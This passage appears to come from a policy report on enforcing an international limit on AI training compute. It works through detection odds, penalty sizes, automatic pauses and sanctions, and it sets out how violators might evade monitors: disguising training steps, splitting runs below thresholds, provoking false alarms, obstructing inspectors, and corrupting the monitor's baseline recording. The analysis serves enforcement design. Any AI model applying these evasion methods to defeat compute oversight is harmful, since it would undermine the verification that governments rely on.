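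If the monitor and an inspector would miss the same violations, the ones that raise an alarm are easier to confirm. The combined chance of catching a violation could then rise from 72% to as much as 80%. But repeated checks would help less, because a well-hidden site would escape every time.

The last row shows that a better monitor can help more than any other change in the table, and it may be possible to build one. Kimpson and colleagues combined a day of five-minute readings into one test with a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and measured a rate of about 0.15%. In theory, the rate would stay near the target even over a month of monitoring, but only if errors in different periods are independent. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a real data centre could have a misleading background signal that lasts for weeks.

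### How large the penalty must be

A violator in this example has a 72% chance of being caught, since the monitor detects 80% of violations and inspectors confirm 90% of those. Suppose a successful violation is worth 10 to it. If it keeps this gain even when caught, the penalty must satisfy

0.72 × penalty > 10

so it has to be about 14. The risk of punishing an innocent site hardly changes this, because each site has only a 0.02% chance of a false finding in any month.

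The penalty can be much smaller if being caught also takes away the gain. Parshall uses this version of the condition, from a textbook on verification by Avenhaus and Canty. The violator then gains 10 only in the 28% of cases where it escapes, so the penalty must satisfy

0.72 × penalty > 0.28 × 10

and about 3.9 is enough. Taking away the gain might mean deleting the forbidden model, but a violator could keep a secret copy. If it managed this half the time, the penalty would have to be about 8.9.

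A smaller penalty is also better for innocent suspects. Once the threat deters everyone, all of the 0.48 findings a year are false. They cause about 6.7 units of harm a year with a penalty of 14, compared with about 1.9 with a penalty of 3.9. Governments should therefore try to recover the gain before increasing the penalty.

These figures depend heavily on how well violators disguise their actions. If the monitor detected only 43% of violations, as in the hardest case for Rahman and Tajdari's program, the chance of being caught would fall to 39%. The penalty would then have to be about 26 if the violator kept its gain, or 16 if the violator lost it.

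### When the gain is a decisive lead

The calculation no longer holds if a successful violation would give one country a lasting military or economic advantage. Suppose that advantage is worth 1,000 and the harshest penalty that other states can impose is 14. If the violator keeps the gain, even certain punishment does not deter it. If it loses the gain when caught, the chance of being caught must still exceed 98.6% to deter it. The violator might also be able to ignore the penalty, since other states would depend on its technology or fear its weapons.

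A pause matters more here because it can stop the training run before the advantage exists. Suppose the run takes 90 days and the monitor checks every 30 days. If the first check detects the run, an immediate pause stops it after 15 days on average. A snapback procedure would take another 30 days to restore sanctions, and the chips could keep running after that.

If errors in the three checks were independent, the monitors and inspectors would stop the run 98% of the time, just short of what deterrence requires. If half of the violations that escape the first check were hidden well enough to escape the other two, that rate would fall to 86%.

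Kimpson and colleagues found a similar limit. In their simulations, the best disguise varied the amount of work in each training step, and 13% of runs that used it escaped detection for a whole day. Nearly all of these would have escaped however long the meter ran. But in a small real experiment, training an equally good model with the disguise took 93% more computing power. The disguise would therefore slow a violator down or force it to find almost twice as many chips, which might attract attention.

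Monthly checks are too slow for the fastest violations, such as the two-day run on 10,000 H100s described earlier. A pause could stop such a run only if monitoring were continuous and the pause began within hours.

### Which steps could be automatic

The table applies the example to four responses. A second inspection has the same error rates as the first, and "independent" means the two teams do not tend to make the same mistakes.

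| Automatic response | Innocent sites affected a year | Chance that the site is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection or pause after an alarm | 24 | 1.6% |
| Sanctions or force after one finding | 0.48 | 43% |
| Sanctions or force after two independent findings | 0.01 | 97% |
| The same, if half of false findings would recur | 0.24 | 57% |

Inspections are the easiest step to automate. The workload would be small compared with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The main drawback is that 24 innocent operators a year would have to let foreign inspectors near their commercial or military secrets.

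A short pause could also be automatic. If each pause lasted seven days, false alarms would stop work for a total of 168 days a year across all the sites, or 0.23% of their operating time. An individual operator would notice it more, because about one innocent site in nine would face a pause each year. The agreement could limit the pause to the suspicious job, so that other services kept running, and compensate operators whom inspectors cleared.

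Sanctions after one finding are harder to justify. If the threat prevented every violation, it would stop one every two years, and innocent countries would suffer sanctions almost as often. The rule would be worthwhile only if a violation did more harm than a wrongful round of sanctions. That could easily be true of an attempt to build a dangerous model, but not of a company's slight breach of a limit.

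A second inspection by a separate team would nearly eliminate wrongful sanctions if the teams' errors were independent. The chance of catching a violator would fall from 72% to 65%, so the penalty would have to rise from 14 to about 15. This looks like a good trade. The pause could stay in place while the second team worked. As with votes in a coalition, the benefit depends on the teams using different evidence. If the second team repeated half of the first team's false findings, wrongful sanctions would still occur about once every four years.

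Given these figures, force should not be automatic. If one finding triggered a strike, 57% of strikes would hit an innocent site. If two were required, the share would be 3% if the errors were independent but 43% if half of false findings recurred, and a government could not easily tell which case applied. Force would also add little where inspectors can enter a site, because they could shut down the chips themselves. It would be most useful where the host keeps inspectors out, but the evidence is weakest there.

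### Staying just below the threshold

If the limit is published, violators know how much they can do safely. They could train many models just under it, or divide one large run among sites too small to register. Random inspections could help because they don't depend on an alarm.

Parshall calculates that a run of 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the limit in the MIRI draft, would need about 130 clusters of 16 chips to finish in two years. An operator could hide a cluster in any of about 235,000 places in the United States. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster before the run ended, if inspectors never overlooked one at a site they visited. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

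This remedy works much less well for small violations. A run just above the MIRI limit would fit on two of these clusters, and by Parshall's formula inspectors would need about 91,000 visits a year for the same chance of success. Random inspections can therefore protect against a large secret project, but they cannot enforce the limit precisely.

At the 200 registered sites in the example, 100 random inspections a year would have a 45% chance of catching a violator who never set off an alarm, as long as the evidence lasted all year. The penalty would have to be about 22. The inspections would also add two false findings a year, four times as many as the alarms produce.

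Governments could instead publish the legal limit but keep the monitor's exact settings secret. Would-be violators would have to stay further below the limit to feel safe. But suspects would find it harder to check whether the trigger had really fired, and a government could more easily invent an alarm or ignore one.

### Provoking false alarms

An operator could deliberately set off alarms with legal work until inspectors ran out of time or stopped taking the alarms seriously. If half of the 200 sites were in one country, ordinary errors would use up 12 of the 20 challenge inspections that the MIRI draft allows there each year. The operator would then need only eight more false alarms before it could train undisturbed.

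Exempting automatic inspections from the quota would solve that problem, but would let a faulty monitor disrupt a country's industry without limit. Inspectors could instead keep a list of harmless patterns at each site and ignore them. Kimpson and colleagues suggest such a list but note that an operator who knew what was on it could adjust its training to match. Charging operators for repeated false alarms would discourage deliberate ones, but would also penalise companies whose legal work looked suspicious.

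A rival could also frame an innocent country by breaking into one of its data centres and running forbidden training there. The hijacked machines in Jiangsu show that the owner of a computer may not control what it does. The rule could therefore require inspectors to establish who controlled the job before sanctions began. The pause would stop the training in the meantime, but the investigation would delay punishment and give every guilty host the excuse that it had been hacked.

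### Obstructing inspectors

A violator that expects a visit can switch off its equipment, move it or keep inspectors waiting at the gate. If these tactics reduced the inspectors' success rate from 90% to 50%, the overall chance of being caught would fall to 40%, and the penalty would have to rise to 25.

Treating a refusal as proof of guilt would be a mistake. Suppose 90% of guilty hosts and 5% of innocent ones refuse entry after an alarm. Guilty hosts would then refuse 0.36 times a year and innocent ones 1.2 times, so only 23% of refusals would come from guilty hosts. A better rule would keep the site paused until inspectors got in. An innocent host could end the pause by letting them in, but it could not undo a false finding of guilt that way. But a host with real military secrets at the site would have to choose between protecting them and using its chips.

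Inspectors who live at the site are harder to keep out. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and checked every truck that left. Staffing 200 sites this way would take 6,000 inspectors, compared with about 100 at the international chemical weapons agency. At the salaries existing agencies pay, they would cost about $480–780 million a year, and AI experts would probably expect higher pay.

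Operators could also interfere before monitoring begins. Kimpson's method depends on a recording of the chip's permitted work, which inspectors use to decide what counts as unusual. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to the data that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss all the training in one of the hidden runs. The monitor still detected undisguised training, so a simple check would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors could avoid this by making the recording on their own chips, but they would have to show that it also worked on the operator's chips, and any mismatch could cause more false alarms.
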